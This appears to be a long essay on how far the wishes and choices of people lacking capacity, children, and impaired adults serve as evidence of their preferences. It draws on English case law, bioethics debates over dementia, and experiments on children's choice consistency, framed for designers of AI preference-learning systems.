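If Margaret's daughter is deciding for her, she still has to consider Margaret's words as evidence of what Margaret wants, even though they have just lost their legal force. Margaret's daily complaints about the stairs count, and so does a letter she wrote ten years ago saying she never wanted to leave. The Act does not rank the letter above the complaints or set a weight for either.

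### How judges weigh wishes

In *ITW v Z* (2009), the court had to decide what will to make for an elderly woman who could no longer make her own. Mr Justice Munby said that a person's wishes are always a significant factor, but that their weight depends on the facts. He listed five things to consider, without claiming that the list was complete.

| Munby's factor | Margaret's "sell it" | What the factor mainly concerns |
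|---|---|---|
| How close she is to having capacity | She understands part of the deal | Evidence of what she wants |
| How strong and consistent her views are | She says it most days, to different people | Evidence of what she wants |
| How it would affect her to know that others had overruled her | She would be upset | Her welfare |
| How rational, sensible and practicable her wishes are | A buyer exists, but she has nowhere to go yet | Partly evidence, partly feasibility |
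| How far her wishes fit the court's overall view of her best interests | The court thinks she would be safer in a flat | What the court will allow |

A preference learner could use the first two factors almost unchanged, but consistency can mislead it. If Margaret says "sell it" every day because she wrongly believes she can go on living there afterwards, the repetition makes her words look more reliable than they are.

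The later factors are less useful as evidence. An impractical wish can still be informative: if she asks to move in with her late husband, nobody can arrange it, but she very probably misses him. The fifth factor, which Munby called crucial, gives her wishes the most weight when the court already thinks they are good for her. That may be a sensible limit on what a court should do, but it doesn't help show what she wants.

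In *Aintree v James* (2013), the Supreme Court considered whose point of view matters. David James, a musician in his sixties, was in intensive care and lacked capacity. His hospital wanted permission to withhold certain treatments, including resuscitation, if he got worse. His family thought he would want to continue treatment. The trial judge refused permission, the Court of Appeal granted it, and James died soon afterwards.

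Lady Hale said that the best-interests test is meant to see things from the patient's own point of view, so what matters is what James valued. She rejected asking what a reasonable patient would want, which two of the appeal judges had seemed to suggest. She still upheld the Court of Appeal's result because James had deteriorated badly by the time it ruled. She also warned that a person's views may have changed under the strain of serious illness, so even clear evidence of their earlier views can mislead.

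*Wye Valley v B* (2015) went furthest in giving weight to the wishes of a person without capacity. Mr B was 73, had a long-standing mental illness, and heard the voices of angels. His foot was badly infected, and doctors expected him to die within days unless they amputated his leg. He refused the operation. He dreaded losing his independence and told the judge he was not afraid of dying. Mr Justice Peter Jackson visited him in hospital and found that he lacked capacity to decide about the operation, but ruled that forcing it on him would not be in his best interests.

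The hospital's lawyer argued that the views of people without capacity deserve less weight in principle. Jackson replied that this is true only in the sense that a capable patient's refusal is final. Once a court has found incapacity, a wish may deserve great weight or very little, and it would be wrong to discount it automatically.

Jackson's approach is hard to reconcile with Munby's first factor, which gives a person's wishes less weight as incapacity deepens. Jackson's approach seems better where the impairment affects only one part of a decision. Mr B could not properly weigh the medical information, but he could easily convey that he valued his independence and his faith. Munby's factor works better as a rough guide when nobody knows which part is impaired.

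### Consent to confinement

Under section 4(6), someone else makes the decision and takes Margaret's wishes into account. The UK Supreme Court gave such wishes direct legal effect on 2 June 2026, in a case about people who live under close supervision and are not free to leave.

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a lawful procedure and access to a court whenever a state deprives someone of liberty. Under the European Court of Human Rights' test, a person is deprived of liberty if they are confined to a restricted space for a material length of time, they have not validly consented, and the state is responsible.

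In *Cheshire West* (2014), the Supreme Court had set an "acid test" for confinement. People without capacity were deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. It did not matter whether they liked the place, because, as Baroness Hale wrote, "a gilded cage is still a cage". Lawyers also took the case to mean that people who lacked the capacity to choose their care could not validly consent to it.

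So a resident's happiness did not affect whether the safeguards applied. The number of people covered grew to an estimated 400,000 or more across the United Kingdom. Walker (2026), in *Rule of law*, an article for the International Bar Association, reports 13,000 cases in England in the year before the ruling and about ten times as many in the year after. By 2024–25 there were 364,900 applications.

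Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to revise the code of practice so that people without capacity could consent by expressing positive wishes and feelings. In the case known as *AGNI*, the Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the Supreme Court whether this would be lawful. All seven judges held that it would be, and overruled *Cheshire West*.

They thought the acid test left out too much. Decision-makers must now consider the whole situation, including the type, duration, effects and purpose of the restrictions, and how normal the setting is. They must also distinguish restrictions other people impose from limits that come from the person's own condition. Prison is the standard comparison in borderline cases.

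### A lower threshold than capacity

The court held that valid consent is separate from legal capacity and requires much less. People can give it if they are conscious of their surroundings, have a basic understanding of their living circumstances, and can show in some way whether they accept them. Their attitude then carries "significant, indeed usually decisive weight". An objection usually points to a deprivation of liberty if the objective circumstances also amount to detention.

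Suppose Margaret has moved into a care home with a locked front door. She has capacity to decide whether to live there only if she can weigh living there against the alternatives, but she can give valid consent if she knows roughly where she is and shows that she is content.

The judges gave two reasons for the lower threshold. The first was that respecting her view is part of respecting her dignity. The second was that whether she is happy where she lives is so basic that she is likely to have a meaningful view of it, even if she is confused about much else. The second reason is about evidence, and it is plausible because people can usually tell that they are miserable even when they can't work out what would help.

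But Margaret may be content in the home without preferring it, since she might be happier somewhere she has never seen. She may also not know that the door is locked, in which case her good mood is evidence that she likes the home but only weak evidence that she accepts the lock. John Locke described a man who wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and argued that the man stays willingly but is not free to leave.

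In one example from Northern Ireland's draft code, a resident could count as consenting if she regularly says she likes where she lives, or seems keen to return after a trip away, as long as she shows no sign of resistance. Eagerness to return is the better evidence because she has something to compare the home with. The draft requires a positive attitude, so the absence of complaint is not enough.

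### When does silence mean something?

The Supreme Court's review of the Strasbourg cases shows how much the meaning of silence depends on the circumstances. In *Mihailovs*, a Latvian man's wife, who was also his guardian, placed him in a care home that he could not leave without her consent. He tried to get out by asking a court to restore his legal capacity and by asking for a different guardian. He later moved to a more open home and did not seek release from it. When his wife proposed another move, he refused because he was satisfied there. The Strasbourg court found that he had been deprived of his liberty in the first home but had tacitly agreed to stay in the second. His silence in the second home was evidence of what he wanted because he had objected when he was unhappy in the first.

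In *HL v United Kingdom* (2004), by contrast, an autistic man who could not consent to treatment spent months in a psychiatric hospital and never tried to leave. But doctors had sedated him on arrival and regularly afterward, and they were ready to detain him formally if he resisted. He would probably have been quiet whether or not he wanted to be there, so his compliance was almost no evidence of what he wanted. The Supreme Court accepted that compliance alone may carry little weight, especially when the person is on drugs that can suppress objections.

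The judges applied these ideas less convincingly to MEG, one of the three people in *Cheshire West*. She lived in a small NHS home, took tranquillisers, and had occasional outbursts during which staff sometimes restrained her. The judges thought she was happy enough there to have validly consented. They noted that staff had not given her the drugs in order to stop her forming a view, and that the drugs did not seem to have had that effect. Only the second point matters when deciding whether her apparent happiness is evidence of what she wanted, because a tranquilliser can hide unhappiness whatever the reason for prescribing it.

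The court added that nobody should infer valid consent when there is serious doubt about a person's attitude. This rule limits what others have the authority to do, and a preference learner should not use it to decide what the person probably wants. If staff think Margaret is 60% likely to be content, they should keep that estimate but not treat her as having consented. The rule makes sense because wrongly inferring consent can deprive her of an independent check on her care, while wrongly declining to infer it only leads to an unnecessary assessment.

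Doubt about a person's consent does not by itself make an arrangement a deprivation of liberty, because the other circumstances may not amount to one. The court also held that people who are catatonic, and cannot express or act on any wish, have no physical liberty to lose. Article 5 therefore does not protect them, even though there is no evidence of what they want.

### Objections to the ruling

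Three charities, Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, had opposed the change. Their best legal argument relied on the difference between status and functional tests. Many of the Strasbourg cases involved people who had lost their legal capacity in general, not just for one decision. One was Rusi Stanev, a Bulgarian man under guardianship who understood his situation well and kept asking to leave his care home. It made sense for judges to look past his legal status and ask what he understood. In the United Kingdom, a finding of incapacity already concerns a particular decision, so the charities argued that it makes no sense to find that someone cannot decide about her care and then find that she has consented to it.

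The court answered that these are different abilities. That distinction is sound, since Margaret may be unable to compare two homes but able to say that she likes this one. But it is a stronger reason to treat her contentment as evidence of what she wants than to call it consent.

The charities also doubted, for practical reasons, that staff could read people's wishes accurately. Some residents agree with whatever a carer suggests, or hide distress because they fear the consequences of complaining. Their wishes can also change from one time to another. A resident who hits out may be objecting to the locked door or reacting to something else. The Official Solicitor, who represents people without capacity in court when nobody else can, warned that anyone staff perceived as consenting could lose their Article 5 right to challenge their confinement.

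The judges accepted that working out a person's wishes would sometimes be difficult or impossible, but thought it would be too crude to ignore everyone's views for that reason. They also said that repeated assessments can be intrusive and upsetting, and pointed to other protections, including annual reviews of care plans and the right to respect for private and family life under Article 8 of the Convention.

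Wells (2026), in *The Discipline of Reasons*, objects that this reverses an old principle. Strasbourg judges have long said that people do not lose Article 5's protection just because they give themselves up to detention, especially if they are legally incapable of agreeing to it. Wells thinks incapacity was meant to call for more vigilance, and that the Supreme Court has instead used it to justify a weaker kind of consent. He also argues that when a person seems content, nothing now triggers the system of review.

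The second criticism is more serious for accuracy. If staff wrongly conclude that Margaret is content, she can lose the independent visit that might have exposed the mistake. Northern Ireland's proposals would reduce this danger somewhat by requiring staff to explain on a form why they think a person is consenting, review that view at least once a year, and reconsider it if the person's wishes change. But the staff who record that she is content might still be the ones responsible for her care.

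The charities criticised the judgment in a joint statement, Mind's *‘The biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation’*. They fear that staff will mistake passivity for consent, even in people who have never known a life without heavy restrictions. Oliver Lewis, a barrister who represented them, told Walker that residents might also appear to consent because they depend on a carer and are afraid to say what they want. Mark Stephens, of the International Bar Association's Human Rights Institute, thought the ruling might be legally correct but would be much harder for overstretched services to apply than the acid test.

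Open Justice Court of Protection's *Commentary on the UK Supreme Court case about deprivation of liberty* collects reactions to the case, which some practitioners welcomed. Lorraine Currie, a mental capacity consultant, saw it as an opportunity to return to common sense.

Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) explain in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland’s Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* that nobody can appeal the ruling to the European Court of Human Rights, because the case decided no particular person's rights and so there is no victim to bring the appeal. The ruling took effect immediately.

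The British government issued short guidance in June. According to Social Work Today, the guidance warns staff that sedatives, fear, pressure or worry about being a burden can affect what people say, and advises them to keep referring cases where wishes fluctuate or an objection is unclear. In September, 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) noted that the government had still not published the fuller guidance it had promised.

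*Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026), on the blog Mental Capacity Law and Policy, describes an October case in which Judge Burrows considered what Article 8 requires for twin sisters whose care did not deprive them of liberty. The same blog's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026) reports that the first detailed ruling on hospital treatment followed in November. If Article 8 turns out to require regular independent checks, Wells will have much less reason to worry about undiscovered mistakes.

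### Children's views

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters affecting them, and requires adults to give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. The committee that monitors the treaty said in 2009 that age alone cannot determine how much weight a child's views receive, because children's understanding also depends on their experience, surroundings and support. The Children Act 1989 similarly requires English family courts to consider a child's wishes in light of the child's age and understanding.

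If two sisters, aged 6 and 14, both tell a judge that they want to live with their father, the judge will probably give the older girl's view more weight, partly because she can better foresee changing schools or seeing less of her mother. But if the younger girl says that she is frightened at her mother's house, her age is a much weaker reason to discount it, because she may be able to report her own fear reliably even if she can't judge living arrangements well. "Age and maturity" is therefore too coarse a measure of how much weight a child's words deserve, unless the judge also considers what those words are evidence of.

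A child's wishes can be clear and still have no legal authority. In *Nielsen v Denmark*, a 12-year-old boy spent five and a half months in a locked psychiatric ward at his mother's request. He ran away, and the police returned him. The Strasbourg court found no deprivation of liberty. In later judgments, it explained the decision on the grounds that his mother had validly consented for him and that he was not capable of expressing a valid opinion. Running away was good evidence that he did not want to be there, so "valid" must refer to the legal force of his opinion.

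The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling concerned people aged 16 and over. Kelly and colleagues note that it did not address how far parents can authorise a child's confinement. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI and children* (2026) reports that in October a High Court judge, Mrs Justice Henke, applied the ruling to a child under 16.

### Dworkin's two reasons for respecting choices

Whether Margaret's wishes should count also depends on why we should respect anyone's choices. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two answers in *Life's Dominion* (1993). On the evidentiary view, we respect people's choices because they generally know their own interests better than anyone else. On the integrity view, which Dworkin preferred, we respect their choices because doing so lets them shape their lives according to their own character and values, even when they choose badly.

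He thought the evidentiary view could not explain how we treat competent adults. We let people smoke even when they admit they would be better off stopping. If we respected choices only as evidence of people's interests, we would have no reason to respect a choice that the chooser herself agrees is bad for her.

Dworkin applied both views to the case of a real patient, Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, a medical student, had visited her and written about her. She read mysteries but jumped around at random in the book, kept painting the same simple picture, and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin then imagined that years earlier, while fully competent, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that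 she now had pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

| | Margo's present wishes | Her earlier document |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentiary view | Little authority, because she no longer knows her interests best | Limited authority, because she had never experienced dementia when she signed |
| Integrity view | No authority, because she can no longer shape her life around lasting values | Full authority, because it expressed those values |

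On the integrity view, giving Margo antibiotics violates her autonomy. Dworkin also thought it was against her interests. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo's pleasure serves her experiential interests, but the document states her critical interests, which he thought she still had after she could no longer remember them. He admitted that we might find it morally unforgivable to let such a happy woman die, but he said that if we saved her, we should not claim to be respecting her autonomy.

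### Dresser's and Jaworska's replies

Rebecca Dresser, an American professor of law and medical ethics, answered Dworkin in 1995. She doubted that most people care as much as he assumed about whether their lives form a coherent story, since many take life a day at a time. People who sign such documents may also know little about dementia and expect constant misery, and if they are wrong, dementia leaves them unable to reconsider. She concluded that doctors should give priority to the patient in front of them, who is enjoying her life and would lose it.

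Dresser's point about ignorance is about evidence. It is strong against a form that someone signed in a hurry after a frightening film, but weaker if Margo had spent ten years nursing her mother through Alzheimer's. Dresser's deeper disagreement with Dworkin would remain even then. Margo might have predicted her future happiness exactly and still have refused to live that way, and no further fact about what she wanted at either time would show which wish should be followed. English law leaves some room for both views. A valid written refusal of treatment binds doctors unless the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it.

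The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that Dworkin had set the standard for autonomy too high. In her view, autonomy requires the capacity to value things, not a grasp of one's whole life. Valuing something is more than wanting it. Someone who merely wants a sandwich would lose nothing if the craving went away, but someone who values a thing thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and her self-worth may depend on living up to it.

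Many people in the earlier and middle stages of Alzheimer's can still do this. One of Jaworska's examples is Dr B, a patient whom the psychologist Steven Sabat had studied. His memory was badly damaged, but he cared a great deal about helping with Sabat's research, which he thought was important, and he dismissed the activities at his day centre as "filler". He could not have organised a research project, and perhaps could not have planned an afternoon. Jaworska argues that other people can make plans for such patients based on what the patients value.

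In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, Dr B has a damaged planner and a largely intact reward function. His failure to arrange his afternoon is poor evidence that he did not care how he spent it, and what he says about the research is much better evidence of what he cares about. Margo's case is less clear because, although she obviously enjoys herself, the story does not show whether she still values anything in Jaworska's sense. If she does not, Jaworska's argument gives no reason to set the old document aside.

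A preference learner relies on the evidentiary view, because it uses choices as signs of what people want. It does not need Dworkin's strong version, in which choices matter because the chooser is the best judge of her own interests. If Margo reaches for the peanut butter more often when she likes it than when she does not, her choice is useful evidence, even if her nurse understands her interests better than she does. So Dworkin's reason for denying authority to Margo's choices does not justify ignoring them as data. But her choices today and the document she signed are evidence of different things, and the designer has to decide which of those things the system should serve.

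The evidentiary view also gives a system no reason to leave a competent adult alone once it is confident that she is making a mistake. If it has good evidence that a smoker would be happier without cigarettes, and she agrees, her choice to buy another packet gives it little reason to let her have it. On the integrity view, she may buy it anyway. Better inference cannot produce that result, so a designer who wants it must separately limit what the system may do with what it has learned.

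## Are minors' choices less reliable than adults'?

How well a 16-year-old's motorcycle purchase shows what he wanted depends on how reliably people his age choose. Nobody can say whether such a purchase was right or wrong, so economists have tested whether each child's choices are consistent with one another. Psychologists have measured abilities that good decisions seem to require, such as memory and self-restraint, and have estimated how randomly teenagers and adults choose in learning games.

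Younger people do worse in most of these studies, but the gap depends heavily on the kind of choice. It may close by age 11 for choices between familiar snacks, but it may last into the twenties for choices made under emotional pressure.

### Two budgets and a contradiction

Economists usually test consistency with GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a girl has 8 dollars to spend on juice and bags of chips, and she tells us what she would buy in each of two shops.

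| | Price of a juice | Price of a bag of chips | Her choice | Cost of her choice in the other shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | $2 | $1 | 3 juices and 2 bags ($8) | $7 |
| Shop B | $1 | $2 | 2 juices and 3 bags ($8) | $7 |

In shop A she could have bought two juices and three bags, with a dollar left for a fourth bag. She turned that down, so she seems to prefer three juices and two bags. In shop B she could have bought three juices and two bags, with a dollar left for another juice. She turned that down too, so she seems to have the opposite preference. If she always likes having more, no fixed ranking of the bundles explains both choices.

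GARP also excludes contradictions that appear only through a chain of choices. If someone's choices rank bundle x above y and y above z, that person must never pick z when x was affordable with money to spare. The economists Sidney Afriat and Hal Varian showed that choices satisfy GARP exactly when a stable, well-behaved utility function could have produced them. Afriat also devised an index based on the share of the budget that contradictions waste. A consistent chooser scores 1, and this girl scores 7/8, or about 0.88, because she wasted an eighth of her budget.

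Passing the test doesn't mean that someone chose well. A boy who always takes as much juice as he can because his brother does will pass, and so will a boy who reliably takes the snack he likes less. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*, ran into a version of this problem when they first tried comparing children with economics professors and graduate students. These adults knew the theory and admitted that they cared more about avoiding embarrassing contradictions than about getting the snacks they liked. Most picked bundles with only one kind of snack because they knew this would guarantee a pass.

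Failing the test doesn't prove that someone made a mistake either, because tastes change. If the girl had eaten a bag of salty chips just before visiting shop A, she might have been thirsty.

### Snacks, pens and lotteries

Harbaugh and colleagues tested 31 second-graders (about 7 years old) and 42 sixth-graders (about 11) from public schools in Eugene, Oregon, and 55 economics undergraduates (about 21 on average). Each participant made all their choices in one session and received only one of the chosen bundles, so that changing tastes would not distort the results.

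Each participant got 11 pages, each listing three to seven bundles of chips and juice. Participants had 30 seconds to circle their favourite on each page, then went through the pages again and could change their choices. The experimenters drew one page at random and let each participant reconsider that choice before handing over the bundle. Since any page could be drawn, participants had a reason to answer every page honestly.

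| Group | Average number of choices that violated GARP, out of 11 | Participants with no violations | Average Afriat index |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| About 11 | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| About 21 | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Simulated random choice | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

Even the 7-year-olds' choices were far from random. The number of violations halved between ages 7 and 11, and then hardly changed. The gap between the youngest group and the undergraduates is smaller in the last column, which shows that contradictions wasted about 7% of the 7-year-olds' budgets and 6% of the undergraduates'. Many of the 7-year-olds' contradictions were probably between bundles that they liked almost equally.

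The task was very easy. Participants did not have to predict anything or stay within a budget, and buying a motorcycle requires both. The undergraduates may also have cared less about the snacks than the children did, which would make adults look worse than they are. The experiment included nobody between 12 and 17, so it supports a conclusion about the 16-year-old only if consistency doesn't dip at those ages.

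Eleven-year-olds did less well in a Belgian experiment. For *Are the smart kids more rational?* (2012), Bruyneel, Cherchye and colleagues asked 100 children aged 5 to 12 to make nine choices among bundles of grapes, mandarins and letter-shaped biscuits. On a consistency test much like GARP, 31% of the kindergarten children, 48% of the third-graders and 53% of the sixth-graders passed. Random choices would have passed about 13% of the time. In a similar experiment by some of the same researchers, 92% of undergraduates passed.

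Bruyneel and colleagues suggest that a third good makes the choice harder, especially for young children. A third good also seems to matter for older adults. In *Consistency in simple vs. complex choices by younger and older adults*, Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2019) found that older adults were as consistent as younger ones with two goods but less consistent with three. The extra good can't be the whole explanation, though, because the undergraduates who chose among three goods did much better than the Oregon undergraduates had with two. The foods and tests also differed, so the pass rates from the two experiments are not directly comparable.

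Caliari, Dardanoni and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Choice Errors in Children*, used an even simpler task with 676 primary-school pupils in and around Naples. They showed each pupil every combination of two or more pens from a set of four, asked for a favourite each time, and then did the same with pencils. To be consistent, a pupil who picked the blue pen when the red one was available could never pick the red one when the blue one was available. The share of pupils who were fully consistent rose from 14% in the first grade to 47% in the fifth, when pupils are 10 or 11.

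The older pupils also chose between lotteries. A coin fell through a board of pins into one of eight pockets, and the pupils could pick a ticket that won in five, six or seven of them. A pupil who understood the game and wanted the prize had no reason to pick any ticket but the one with seven. Yet only about 55% of fifth-graders at a school in a poor area chose it, and 67% at a school in a richer area.

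The researchers gave the same problem to 54 adults from an online craft group, whose average age was 58, and only 20 chose the best ticket. This sample was small and unusual, and in another experiment with a similar choice, only about 9% of university students took the worse lottery. But the law holds both groups to their bargains, so a child who chooses worse than university students may not choose worse than adults in general.

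Caliari and colleagues explain the errors with a model in which children overlook some of the options. A child notices each pen with probability γ and then takes her favourite among the pens she has noticed. If there are two pens and she notices at least one, the probability that she takes the one she prefers is

γ / (1 − (1 − γ)²) = 1 / (2 − γ)

At the school in the poorer area, the estimate of γ for pencils rose from 0.67 in the first grade to 0.92 in the fifth. With two pencils, this means a first-grader would get her favourite about 75% of the time and a fifth-grader about 93%.

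The Naples model and the noisy-choice model with a rationality parameter β can fit the same error rate but imply different things about preferences. Under the noisy-choice model, a child rarely misses something she likes much better, whereas in the Naples model she overlooks a pencil she adores as often as one she slightly prefers. A preference learner based on the noisy-choice model would therefore treat an overlooked favourite as a sign that she had no strong preference.

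### Children may still be learning what they like

Both models assume that the child has a settled ranking and sometimes fails to act on it. Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2019), in *The development of consistent decision-making across economic domains*, found evidence that some inconsistency arises instead because children don't know their own preferences well. Children aged 5 to 11 chose between pairs of toys, between ways of sharing with another child, and between lotteries. Their consistency was related to this self-knowledge, and general skills such as attention and logical reasoning could not fully explain how consistency developed.

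Children's knowledge of their own preferences also grew at different rates for toys, sharing and lotteries. With toys, they gradually learned both what they liked most and what they liked least. With sharing they learned what they liked most, and with lotteries what they liked least. So a 6-year-old who contradicts herself about lotteries may still know clearly which toy she wants. If she has no view about lotteries yet, observing more of her choices will not reveal one.

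The Naples data also support this. *Exploring Choice Errors in Children* (Caliari, Dardanoni and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, reports that pupils who made one kind of error with pens and pencils were more likely to make the other kind with them, and the same was true of lotteries. But errors with pens and pencils were a poor predictor of errors with lotteries. An estimate of a child's reliability based on one kind of choice may therefore be nearly useless for another.

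### Reasoning matures before self-restraint

Choices about snacks and pencils don't involve the temptation to do something people will regret for years. Lawyers and judges have relied mostly on psychology for evidence about more serious decisions. *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the largest studies, with more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in cities in China, Colombia, Cyprus, India, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States.

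Each person spent two hours on a set of tasks and questionnaires. The researchers combined the results into two scores.

| Score | What participants did |
|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | Repeated strings of digits backwards, did a working-memory task, and produced as many words as they could in a minute |
| Psychosocial maturity | Answered questions about resisting peer pressure, chose between money now and more money later, learned to avoid decks of cards that lose money, and solved a puzzle in which the researchers timed the pause before the first move |

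Cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 and changed little after 16, while psychosocial maturity kept rising at a roughly steady rate past 18. Icenogle and colleagues call this difference a "maturity gap" and conclude that 16-year-olds may be able to deliberate like adults, but even young adults may choose immaturely when excited or upset.

The finding about reasoning is firmer. It held in nearly every country, with Jordan the clear exception. *Economic Behavior of Children and Adolescents* (Sutter, Zoller and Glätzle-Rützler, 2018) surveys other work that fits it. In one experiment on learning from coloured balls drawn from an urn, participants from about age 15 increasingly updated their beliefs as adults do. In another, 191 Austrians aged 10 to 17 played simple strategic games, and their reasoning was much like university students' and hardly varied with age.

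The age pattern for self-restraint varied far more between countries. In the United States, self-restraint rose through the teens and levelled off in the twenties. In Colombia it rose until the mid-twenties and then fell, and in Kenya and Jordan it showed no significant age pattern. *Coming of Age* (Icenogle, 2018), a doctoral thesis on the same data, reported "numerous deviations" from the expected pattern, including countries where self-restraint matured as early as reasoning or earlier. Icenogle thought that separate age limits were reasonable at least in the United States, but that the implications for policy elsewhere were unclear.

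The tests of self-restraint were also fairly calm. Staff tested people one at a time and measured peer pressure with a questionnaire, so nobody had to make a decision in front of friends. These scores could plausibly predict what a 17-year-old does in a showroom with three friends urging him on, but this study did not test that.

A more basic difficulty is that the researchers counted patience as maturity in choices between money now and money later. A boy who chooses a smaller sum today may be failing to restrain himself, or he may care less about next year. We can't tell which from his choice alone, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave. Sutter and colleagues treat patience as a preference, and conclude that young children are relatively impatient and willing to take risks, and that both tendencies weaken with age. If the boy does care less about next year, a system that corrected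 his choices for "immaturity" would replace his preferences with an older person's.

### How random are teenagers' choices?

Other researchers estimate the randomness of choices directly. In a typical task, someone repeatedly chooses between symbols on a screen, wins or loses points, and has to learn which symbols pay. A simple learning model updates the value V of the chosen symbol after each result r:

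new V = old V + ε(r − old V)

The learning rate, ε, sets how far one result moves the estimate, and a parameter like β sets how closely choices follow the learned values. The experimenter knows the right answers, as in Xing's experiment with rotated bars, so the model can separate noise from preference if everyone wants the points.

In *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood* (2024), Scholz, Waltmann and colleagues fitted models of this kind to the choices that 93 people aged 12 to 42 made in three learning tasks. In one task, younger participants' choices followed rewards less closely, but the correlation with age was only 0.24. Participants' responses to losses did not change with age.

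A person's noise was fairly stable across tasks. People who chose more randomly after rewards in one task tended to do so in the other two, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.52, whereas learning rates in one task did not predict those in another. This seems to conflict with the Naples finding that errors over pencils and lotteries were unrelated, but these three tasks all involved learning by trial and error, so they were much more alike than choices over pencils and lotteries. A person's noise may carry over between similar decisions without being a general trait.

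Two later studies support the age trend, though they measured different things. *Linking reinforcement learning, working memory, and choice dynamics to age and symptoms* (2025) modeled the decisions of 193 people aged 12 to 24 as races between options, in which an option can get a random head start. The head starts varied less at older ages, so chance had less influence on older participants' choices. Symptoms of anxiety and depression made no clear difference.

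The other study, *Reward‐specific learning parameters change across normative adolescent development* (2025), followed the same young people over time, which helps rule out generational differences as the explanation for its results. It found that as participants got older, single rewards moved their estimates less, and they became more sensitive to how often an option won, regardless of how much it won. The second change is not obviously an improvement, because an option can win often and still lose money overall.

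Scholz and colleagues likewise found a bias that is stronger in adults than in adolescents. People tend to act when they see a chance of reward and hold back when they see a threat, even if the task calls for the opposite. So teenagers' choices may contain more random error but less of at least one systematic error, and a single β for each age would miss the difference in systematic error.

Some of the apparent randomness may also be deliberate, because picking a symbol that currently looks worse can be a sensible way to learn about it. Researchers mostly can't distinguish this from carelessness in these tasks. A boy who tries a different sport every month has more to learn about his own tastes than a man of 40 who has played tennis since school. A model that treated the boy's switching as noise would infer that he had no strong preferences, when he was still forming them.

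### What does this imply for an age line at 18?

*When Does a Juvenile Become an Adult?* (Cohen, Bonnie and colleagues, 2016) reports that all but two American states lowered the age of majority from 21 to 18 in the early 1970s, when the voting age fell, and that no state thoroughly reviewed the research on development first.

People can make calm, simple choices reliably before they turn 18. Eleven-year-olds in Oregon chose snacks as consistently as undergraduates, and reasoning seems to level off at about 16. But Cohen and colleagues cite evidence that emotion still disrupts the judgement of people aged 18 to 21 in ways that resemble its effects on teenagers, so 18 may be too low a limit for emotional choices. Icenogle and colleagues therefore propose two age limits, perhaps 16 for decisions made without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and 18 or later for all others.

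Two age limits, one for calm decisions and one for heated ones, would fit the evidence better than a single limit, but somebody would have to decide which limit applies, and the same purchase can be calm or heated. For example, a 16-year-old who has saved for two years chooses a motorcycle calmly, while a 19-year-old may buy the same model in ten minutes because his friends are cheering and the discount ends at noon.

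Any age limit also hides large differences between people of the same age. In the Oregon experiment, 26% of the 7-year-olds made no inconsistent choices, while 35% of the undergraduates made at least one. In the 11-country study, age accounted for only about 9% of the variation in self-restraint. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen 16-year-old would score higher than a randomly chosen 20-year-old about 44% of the time. Imprecise measurement exaggerates the overlap somewhat, but age is still weak evidence of a particular person's self-control.

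Physical maturity is not a simple substitute either. *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence* reports that adolescents with more mature skeletons had better working memory and faster mental processing than others their age. But *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* (2022), which followed 141 children between the ages of 11 and 18, found that boys in advanced puberty had weaker self-control and took more risks than other boys their age. A dealer who judged by appearance might therefore trust a tall, bearded 16-year-old with a choice that requires self-control, which he may have less of than other boys his age.

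## Are the choices of mentally impaired or drunk people less reliable?

Researchers have tested mentally impaired people and drinkers in much the same ways as they tested children. Many seriously ill patients do badly on tests of understanding and reasoning, but many do well. Drinking has little effect on whether people's choices contradict one another, even at levels well above the legal limit for driving. But people can make consistent choices while drunk that they would not make sober.

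### How many people lack capacity?

Most of the evidence concerns medical treatment, because doctors need a patient's consent. *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* (Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson, 2011) reviewed 43 studies of adults without severe mental illness. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* (2020) covers psychiatric patients, who are shown in the third and fourth rows below.

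| Group | Share who lacked capacity to decide about treatment |
|---|---|
| Healthy older people | 2.8% |
| Patients on general medical wards | 26% |
| Psychiatric patients with various diagnoses | 29% |
| People with schizophrenia or similar disorders | 52% |
| People with Alzheimer's disease | 54% |
| People with learning disabilities | 68% |

The psychiatric figures are medians from studies whose results varied widely. Estimates of the share of people with schizophrenia and similar disorders who could decide ranged from 26% to 67%. The figures in the second and third rows are still surprisingly close, given that one group is in hospital for problems such as heart disease and the other for mental illness.

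Diagnosis matters within psychiatry too. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, which used the records of more than 17,000 patients in South London, found incapacity most often in people with developmental or organic disorders (those with a physical cause, such as dementia) and least often in people with personality disorders. The share of patients whom staff found to lack capacity fell over the study period. The researchers suggest that staff at first assessed mainly obvious cases and later assessed people routinely. If so, the recorded rate fell because staff assessed different patients, and patients' abilities may not have changed.

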